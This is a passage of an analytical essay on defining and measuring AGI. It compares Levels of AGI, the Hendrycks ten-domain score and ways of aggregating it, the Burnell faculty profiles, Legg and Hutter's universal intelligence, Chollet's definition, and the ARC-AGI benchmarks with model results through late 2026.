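The two columns separate narrow systems from general ones. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a Virtuoso in the narrow column. A system counts as "Competent AGI" only if it reaches the 50th percentile at most tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the language models of the time one level lower, as "Emerging AGI".

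That label is easy to misread, because it could mean an early form of AGI or something that is not AGI yet. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) mistakenly reports that Morris and colleagues rated current systems as competent narrow AI and not as any level of genuine AGI.

The table also treats generality as binary, with systems either narrow or general. A system that matches the median skilled adult at 45% of tasks fits neither category well, because it is too versatile to be narrow but falls short of "most tasks". Yet Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks at which a system reaches a target level, which can vary by degree. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between the two, for systems that handle diverse tasks in several domains. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* has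 its own graded scale of generality for AI agents.

Even with extra columns, "most tasks" has no definite meaning until someone lists the tasks. A list with fifty kinds of writing and two tests of memory would favour a language model. Levels of AGI provided terms for describing test results, but not the tests themselves.

### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the tests. The group of 33 includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who often criticises claims about AI, and the psychologist Kevin McGrew. They define AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its cognitive abilities.

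To measure this, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests rely on. Psychologists developed the theory through factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow abilities (such as remembering a list of words) at the bottom, a smaller number of broad abilities above them, and general intelligence at the top.

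Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains, each weighted 10%. The table shows their scores for GPT-4 (released in 2023) and GPT-5 (2025), with each domain rescaled from 0 to 100.

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding long documents, finding typos | 60 | 100 |
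| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic puzzles, planning a trip, inferring what someone else knows | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a long film | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 40 | 40 |
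| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong with a picture, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Reading, copying and reacting quickly | 30 | 30 |
| Total (average) | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is clearly jagged by this measure, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Its performance is also uneven within domains. Its score of 40 for retrieval combines four of the six points for fluency with none of the four for avoiding "hallucinations", meaning invented facts. Its score for speed is low even though it reads, writes and calculates quickly, because it was slow on several other tests that involve images, sounds or moving a pointer.

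The scores are less objective than a percentage suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but do not provide a fixed set of questions with an automatic marking scheme. They expect people to test systems by hand, with the best materials available at the time, and accept that different graders could reach different totals. They avoid a fixed benchmark because developers can train a model on it, or on very similar questions, which is harder to do with a broad description of a task.

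A well-educated adult would also probably not score 100%. The sample questions ask for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the solution to a calculus problem, and many people with good degrees would get at least one wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes someone who has mastered everything in the test rather than a typical graduate. Their threshold is therefore stricter than their definition, which refers to a well-educated adult, and most such adults would fail to meet it.

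When the paper came out in October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026, their website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's 57% is often useful as an illustration, but several newer generations have replaced that model, so its score is very little evidence of how the best systems of late 2026 would do.

### How should the ten scores be combined?

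Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the total of 57, an arithmetic mean, can hide a missing ability. A system could score 90% overall with 0% for memory storage, and this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which is hard to reconcile with taking an average. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

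A geometric mean is stricter. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero reduces the result to zero. On this measure GPT-5 has made no progress towards AGI, and the same would be true of a system with nine perfect scores and one zero. The usual way to avoid this is to replace the zero with a small positive number, called a floor.

The overall score then depends on the floor chosen for memory. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's nine other scores multiply to about 0.00726. With a floor of one millionth, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores is 0.15, or 15%. A floor of one thousandth gives 31%, and a floor of one billionth gives 8%. All three floors are negligible amounts of memory, and no experiment could determine which to use.

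Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, deals with this by averaging over many ways of combining the scores. The method uses the generalised mean, which for scores s₁ to sₙ is:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Take a system with just two scores, 100 and 25:

- With p = 1, the formula is the arithmetic mean, which is 62.5.
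- As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is 50.
- With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is 40.
- As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score, 25.

Fourati plots Mₚ for every p between −1 and 1. The final score is the average height of this curve, calculated as the area under it divided by the width of the range. A system with ten equal scores has a flat curve, so its final score equals its arithmetic mean, while a jagged system's final score is much lower than its mean.

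GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, and repeating the calculation with the published domain scores gives about 23%. The formula still needs a floor, for which Fourati chose one millionth, but the choice matters less than it does for the geometric mean:

| Floor (on a scale of 0 to 1) | GPT-5, geometric mean | GPT-5, area under the curve |
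|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 31% | 28% |
| One millionth | 15% | 23% |
| One billionth | 8% | 22% |

This is an improvement, and the measure also gives the amnesiac system a sensible score. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero would earn about 38%, compared with 90% under the arithmetic mean.

However, the measure is very sensitive to how the domains are divided. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing long-term memories (where GPT-5 scored 0) and retrieving them (where it scored 40) as separate domains. Burnell and colleagues' list of ten faculties has just one for memory, which covers both. If we merge the two domains and give them their average score of 20, the zero disappears and GPT-5's area score rises from 23% to about 54%. The arithmetic mean rises only from 57% to 61%. Psychologists could reasonably draw the boundary in either place, so it is worrying that the area score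 depends so much on that choice.

Fourati justifies the stricter scoring by arguing that mental abilities depend on one another and that the weakest component limits a complex system. As evidence, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to GPT-5's 24% under the stricter scoring than to its 58%. I would not give this much weight even if the numbers matched perfectly, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are on different scales.

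Using a geometric mean is also questionable in principle. A blind mathematician would score close to zero for visual processing, and therefore close to zero overall, yet clearly has general intelligence. People can manage without a particular ability, often by using others in its place. A system's weakest ability does limit it on tasks that need that ability, but how many tasks need it is an empirical question that no averaging formula can answer.

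### Profiles in place of a score

Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris, avoid the problem by not calculating a total. Their 2026 framework divides cognition into eight basic faculties and two that combine them:

- The basic faculties are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses).
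- The combined faculties are problem solving and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues' list differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues in ways that would affect whether a system is judged to be AGI. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, although they would still measure it separately. They include physical movement under generation, while Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skills. They also treat attention and metacognition as separate faculties, neither of which is among the ten domains of the earlier definition.

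In the first of an evaluation's three stages, researchers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be "held out", meaning the questions stay private so the system cannot have met the answers in training. An independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, since a system may do well at multiple-choice questions because of the format rather than because it has the faculty being tested.

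The second stage is to give the same tasks to the human baseline, adults who finished upper secondary school. The third is to plot a profile of the system that shows the percentage of these adults it outperforms in each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks, while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no sample captures everything people can do. They do not say which profile of abilities would be enough for AGI.

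A profile is more informative than a total, but it doesn't remove the problem of aggregation. Someone still has to combine many task results into one score for memory, and an average could hide a complete failure to store new memories, just as the total did. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is AGI also has to decide how to get one from the ten percentages.

The framework included profiles of only hypothetical systems, partly because good tests for several faculties did not exist. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest to encourage people to write such tests, with $200,000 in prizes, on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. It covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on 16 April 2026.

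### What the contest produced

Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, was one of the winners in the executive functions track. In half of the games, the player gathers resources or builds a farm, and the goal changes partway through. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of the two designers, reports that some models noticed the change but did not abandon their plan. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five in-game days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. In the other games, which resemble Pokémon battles, some models wasted turns confirming what they had already learned.

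The designer's five human testers found the battle games trivial, which suggests that the games expose a real weakness in the models. But five testers are too few to represent adults in general, so their results cannot show what percentage of people a model outperforms.

Another entry tested planning by asking models to schedule employees' shifts. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) explains that a conventional optimisation program can find the best possible schedule, so each answer gets a score from 0 to 100 according to how close it comes. The problems ranged from 105 shift assignments to 3,360. These four models did best:

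| Model | Average | Small problems | Medium problems | Large problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 71.1 | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.1 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth on average but second on the largest problems, so the models' ranking isn't stable even within one narrow kind of planning. The scores also measure the models against a perfect schedule, not against people. A person filling 3,360 slots by hand might well do worse than all four models, in which case a score of 31 would be superhuman.

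The results came out on 1 June, according to the nocode.tech opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. It reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, and that commenters on the forum Hacker News accused another winner of submitting AI-generated work. The contest was for designing tests, so it did not produce a ten-faculty profile of any model. The entries described here would need much larger human samples before they could contribute to one.

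### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Intelligence tests work partly because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. A psychologist can therefore test someone for an hour or two and make reasonable guesses about abilities the test did not cover. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without referring to psychologists' work on it, even though that work already includes a definition.

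The same guesses are much riskier for a machine. A person with GPT-5's marks in mathematics and reading would almost certainly be able to remember yesterday's conversation. Abilities do go together across AI models to some extent, since Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many abilities improve with the amount of computation used in training. A model with more training is therefore likely to be better at most things than a model with less, but we can't infer that a model with human-level mathematics has human-level memory.

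A good score can also depend on features of the test that would make no difference to a person. *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2019) gives the example of a DeepMind program that played the video game Breakout at a "human level". Small changes to the picture, such as to its brightness, made the program play much worse but did not affect people. Today's models are far more robust than that program, but equal scores on one version of a test still don't guarantee equal ability on another.

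Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a related problem, "capability contortions", in which workarounds hide a missing ability. A model can seem to have a long-term memory if its developers put a huge amount of text in its context window, the material it can take into account at once. It can seem to recall facts reliably if it looks them up with a search tool. They argue that long contexts require a lot of computation and are inadequate for work that requires weeks of accumulated experience.

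Burnell and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They focus on what a system can accomplish, not how, and would test the whole system with its built-in tools. If an assistant searches its records of old conversations and correctly reports what a user told it on Monday, they would count that as showing some memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more likely to attribute the correct answer to the search than to memory.

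Burnell and colleagues' argument seems stronger when the aim is to predict what a system can do, because an employer doesn't care where a correct answer is stored. But the distinction still matters if the workaround fails in situations that the test did not cover. Evaluators can find out by testing for those failures directly, for example by checking whether the assistant gets better at a job over several weeks, instead of ruling out certain mechanisms in advance.

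The people who write these tests are often the most cautious about them. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) presents five measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and states in the subtitle that they are not a validated scale of metacognition. Turn Bench's designer doubts that language models have "cognition" in the human sense, and also questions whether the test captured their best performance, since the wording of a prompt can change how well a model performs. The designer is most concerned that very little research connects language models' test results with their success at work, as decades of research have done for people.

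Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They list construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to), the quality of the tasks and the randomness of models' answers among the main sources of uncertainty. They think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have abilities with no human equivalent. They reply that the ten faculties are a hypothesis and a starting point.

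If the hypothesis is right, a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do, and a system without such weaknesses will do well at a wide range of tasks outside the tests. Researchers could test both predictions by comparing systems' profiles with their performance in actual work. Until they do, a high score on a human test is good evidence that a machine can do that kind of test, but weaker evidence of the general ability that the same score would indicate in a person.

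### Which humans count as "human-level"?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot define AGI, however good the tests are. People differ in their abilities, education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining the results. Saying that a machine performs "at the level of a human" therefore has no definite meaning. Majumdar adds that people are not general in any formal sense. They are good at tasks their environment prepared them for, and often fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as arithmetic with very large numbers.

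The first objection is correct about the phrase on its own, but a researcher can answer it by choosing a particular group of people and testing them under stated conditions, as Burnell and colleagues propose. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, like the length of a metre, but it works if everyone uses the same one. At present, researchers use different groups. Levels of AGI compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult who has mastered the whole test, and Burnell and colleagues use adults who finished upper secondary school. One system could be above the human level by Burnell and colleagues' standard and below it by the other two.

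Even with an agreed sample, "human-level" can mean something that few humans achieve. Half the sample is above the median in any one faculty, but if the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the real proportion would be higher, though still well below half. A system that beat the median in every faculty would therefore be more consistently good than most of the people it was compared with. Probably nobody in a sample of ordinary size would be at the 99th percentile in all ten.

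This suggests that requiring a machine to pass in every faculty is stricter than requiring it to match a typical person. There may be good reasons to be strict. People can usually ask someone else for help with their weaknesses, whereas a company that replaced a whole department with copies of one system would have the same weakness everywhere. But that argument depends on how we intend to use the system, and it does not follow from the idea of human-level ability.

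Majumdar's second objection matters less to these frameworks, because they aim to compare machines with people and do not claim that people can solve every possible problem. Majumdar proposes that any claim of AGI should specify a set of tasks, how often each kind comes up, a measure of success and a limit on resources such as time and computing power. Majumdar also proves that a system can meet such a standard for one mix of tasks and fail it after an arbitrarily small change in the mix. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that real systems are usually this fragile.

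Burnell and colleagues' protocol already meets much of Majumdar's demand, since it fixes the tasks, the scoring and the conditions. It does not specify how much each kind of task matters. Treating ten faculties as equally important is a convenient assumption, but neither the psychology of intelligence nor the mathematics of averages gives a reason to think the world needs them in equal amounts.

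## Can AGI be defined by the ability to learn new things?

A test of existing abilities can miss how a system performs when the task changes. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) pointed out in *Universal Intelligence* that changing the rules of chess would have made Deep Blue useless until people reworked it, while Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, would still have been a formidable player. Some researchers therefore define intelligence by how well a system handles tasks that are new to it. The most general such definition is a formula that nobody can calculate. A later definition led to the ARC-AGI tests. By late 2026, the best models scored above 95% on all three versions, at least under favourable conditions.

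### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, such as a game. At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent uses everything that has happened so far to choose its next action. Nobody tells the agent what the goal is, so it has to discover what produces reward, much as a dog learns a trick from treats.

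The formula adds up the agent's success in every environment and gives simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. μ is one of them.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
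- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Because E is infinite, its environments cannot all be weighted equally. The formula therefore specifies how much each kind of task should matter, which the ten-faculty profiles leave open. It is less clear whether its weights are good ones, since a simple environment is not necessarily important.

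Suppose there were only two environments. In both, the agent spends ten rounds guessing how a coin will land and earns 0.1 for each correct guess. In the steady game, the coin always lands heads. In the alternating game, it alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. If the shortest programs for the two games were 3 and 5 bits long (real ones would be longer), the games' weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. The table compares three agents, all of which guess heads in the first round.

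| Agent | Reward in steady game | Reward in alternating game | Υ | Υ if the weights swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses heads | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.094 |
| Guesses the opposite of the last result | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.044 | 0.128 |
| Guesses heads until its first mistake, then the opposite of the last result | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.153 | 0.144 |

The last agent's score, for example, is 1/8 × 1.0 + 1/32 × 0.9 = 0.153. It loses one round while it finds out which game it is in, but it still scores highest because it can handle both.

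The final column illustrates a problem with the definition. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, formally, on the reference machine that runs it. A language with a short command for alternating patterns could make the alternating game the simpler one. The first two agents would then swap ranks, though the adaptable agent would still rank highest.

Legg and Hutter's earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, notes that changing the reference machine changes complexities by at most a fixed constant. But complexity appears in an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports that they suggested choosing the machine with the fewest internal states. This would make the scores definite but wouldn't show that they are right.

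Even if researchers agreed on a machine, nobody could calculate the score. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this to the halting problem, the fact that no general method can tell whether any given program will stop. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment would mean ruling out every shorter program, including those that might run forever. The same paper suggests favouring environments that a computer can simulate quickly. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter describe finding a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity as the key challenge.

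The formula also has no human baseline and no score at which a system becomes an AGI. It would put a thermostat, a person and AIXI (Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which no computer could run) on a single scale, and AIXI would score highest if it used the same reference machine as the measure.

### Chollet's definition

The adaptable agent in the coin games did well partly because its programmer knew both patterns in advance. Universal intelligence gives the agent full credit for its performance anyway. It penalises slow learning, because the agent misses rewards in the meantime, but it does not penalise knowledge the programmer built in.

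The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition in 2019 that does. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who quote the definition in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, list three things it takes into account:

- Priors are what the system knows before it starts.
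- Experience is the practice or data it gets.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the new tasks differ from what it has practised.

By this definition, a program that masters a board game after twenty games is more intelligent than one that needs twenty million to reach the same level. A program with an expert's strategy already written into it has not acquired any skill by learning. ARC Prize applies the same idea to AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does.

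To use the definition, we need to know what a system knew beforehand, which is very hard to determine for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Chollet therefore wrote tasks for which earlier experience should be almost no help. He assumed only basic notions that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical.

### The first two versions of ARC-AGI

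The original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, came out with Chollet's paper. The player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 squares wide, and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule. One might be to fill every closed shape with yellow.

People need about 30 seconds per task, according to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the two people who tried the private tasks solved nearly all of them. The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, solved only about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and making language models larger hardly helped. During the 2024 competition, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024), largely because teams began training their models further during the test itself. OpenAI's o3, a model that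 reasons at length before it answers, made the decisive advance late that year.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules with several interacting steps, and its tasks take people about 300 seconds on average. More than 400 people tried the tasks, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two people had solved. ARC Prize describes this as 100% solvability, which is true of the group but doesn't mean a typical person could solve every task.

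The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Competition entries must run offline on limited hardware, so they usually lag behind commercial models, but they have caught up quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December with 91.25%, and that three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

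| Version | Released | Early result | Best result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% (2020 competition) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (best commercial model at launch) | 100% |

These scores don't necessarily show that the models became efficient learners. ARC Prize believes practice explains part of the improvement on the first two versions. A company can ask a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The model then hasn't seen the exact puzzles in the private test, but it has trained on others like them.

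ARC Prize found a hint of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or of which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the test's own colour code. The model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC-AGI material, although we can't tell from this how much that material raised its score. By Chollet's definition, a high score after that much practice is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same score without it.

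### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third version replaced the static puzzles with the games described earlier. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any square. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go".

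Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for some easy opening levels. They also treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This practical test is related to Legg and Hutter's idea of measuring complexity by the length of a program.

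ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game stayed in consideration if at least two of them completed every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The final collection has 25 public games and 110 private ones. ARC Prize uses half of the private games to test commercial models and the other half for its competition.

ARC Prize scores each completed level by dividing the human baseline's number of actions by the system's number and squaring the result. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. ARC Prize gives later levels more weight and limits the extra credit for beating the baseline.

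A system that completed every level but always took 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. A system that played some games perfectly but failed to finish many others might get the same score, so a score can't be read as the percentage of games won.

### What GPT-6 Astra did

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Newer models did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, less than six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% with a harness that kept the model's reasoning between moves, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter.

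Those two figures are the best result in each harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize published the full set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7%, compared with 35.2% in the standard harness. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the improvement probably came from keeping a better record of the game. This supports OpenAI's view that the standard harness mostly exposed a problem with memory. But that doesn't excuse the lower score if deciding what to remember is part of learning, as it surely is for people.

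With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the median successful human player. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after those systems could finish the games.

Judging by its notes, Astra did this with a compact algebraic shorthand it invented for objects, positions and plans. One line, for example, recorded that one coloured bar should extend to 3 and another retract to 2. In a separate experiment where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and later added programs to handle combat and moving guards.

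ARC Prize's efficiency measure counts each action in the game but not the computation a model uses to choose it. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered all 55 games in that set, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra learned from less experience than people did, but at far greater expense. Chollet's definition is about experience, so the number of actions is the more relevant figure, but calling Astra more efficient than people would be misleading without saying in what respect.

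ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and wrote that Astra "clears this bar", but did not accept a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

### Newer scores

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider adapter in November 2026. According to Faisal, it scored 70.3% in the standard harness, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. ARC Prize's results page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, probably also with an adapter, so the choice of harness determines whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's model looks like the better learner. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without.

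Smaller models score far lower on the same page. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 5.8% in October. But a specially designed harness can make up much of the difference. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model, one graphics card and no internet access. The system tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves, then saved confirmed rules, useful scripts and rejected guesses in files. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, none of which was sufficient alone.

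Such a system is impressive engineering, but some of its knowledge comes from the engineer, and that help can be narrow. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness from Duke University, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored about 99% on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program and test its predictions. The system also reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. ARC Prize doesn't count results on public games as evidence of progress towards AGI, because designers can prepare for those games.

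The provider adapter contains no strategies for these games, so the 99.9% is much better evidence about Astra than a similar score from a custom harness would be. Practice is harder to rule out. Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that solving the games "the right way", without brute force or "training on millions of games", would take the ingredients of human intelligence on a very small scale. ARC Prize made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes practice less useful. But outsiders can't check what a company trained its model on, so they can't measure the experience that Chollet's definition requires them to account for.

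### Chollet's stopping rule

If models can practise for any published test, passing one cannot prove that AGI has arrived. In December 2024, when o3 did well on the first version of his test, Chollet proposed making new tests until it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. At that point, by his definition, AGI will have arrived.

The ARC-AGI series follows this approach. It is designed to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, which the *ARC-AGI-3* report calls "definitionally a moving target". Each test is therefore meant to be replaced after models master it.

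The rule is useful because it doesn't require a list of abilities or a way to average them, and because a single good counterexample is enough to show that AGI hasn't arrived. A system also gains nothing by practising for last year's test, because the next task can be about anything.

The rule's weakness is that nobody can directly observe that such tasks are impossible to create, only that people have tried and failed. Those people might have lacked imagination, money or time. According to the report, thinking of ideas for games was often harder than building them. ARC-AGI-3 had a public preview in July 2025, eight months before its launch, and a model with the provider adapter beat it less than six months after launch. If tests take longer to make than to beat, there will be periods without a good one even if plenty of suitable tasks exist. The rule needs some limit on the search, such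 as a year of well-funded attempts, before anyone can use it to decide whether AGI has arrived.

Anyone who applies the rule also has to decide whether physical tasks count. Goldfeder and colleagues mention a test from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Most adults would find this easy, but a language model without a body can't do it.

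ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, may depart from the rule in another way. Faisal reports that it is planned for early 2027 and will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. The designers could still keep to inventions that many people find easy, such as a game for a bored child. But if the test requires inventions that most people could never make, an AI's failure would no longer show that it lacks something ordinary people have.

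### Is any intelligence general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, object to using people as the standard. Like Majumdar, they argue that human intelligence is specialised, and they trace this to evolution, which made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival. People find walking across a cluttered room easier than chess, yet computers mastered chess first. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human chess player, is weak compared with an ordinary chess program. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people see themselves as general because they rarely notice the tasks they can't do.

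Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

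That answer is convincing about people but barely weakens Chollet's definition, which already limits the range of tasks to skills humans can acquire. Chollet says that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, so this part of the dispute is mostly about whether "general" is a good name. Chess programs are also a poor counterexample if intelligence means efficient learning, because their programmers supplied much of the skill.

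They also object to universal intelligence on the basis of the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method is best for every problem. The theorem applies when all possible problems count equally, but Legg and Hutter's formula is designed to give simple problems more weight, so some agents can do better than others overall. The more practical part of the objection still holds. A system with a fixed amount of energy will usually do better on a few tasks if it doesn't also have to prepare for countless others.

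Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do things that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. This keeps the most useful part of Chollet's definition without limiting intelligence to what people can do, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

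### Hassabis's 1911 test

Hassabis has proposed a very demanding test. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), it would check whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

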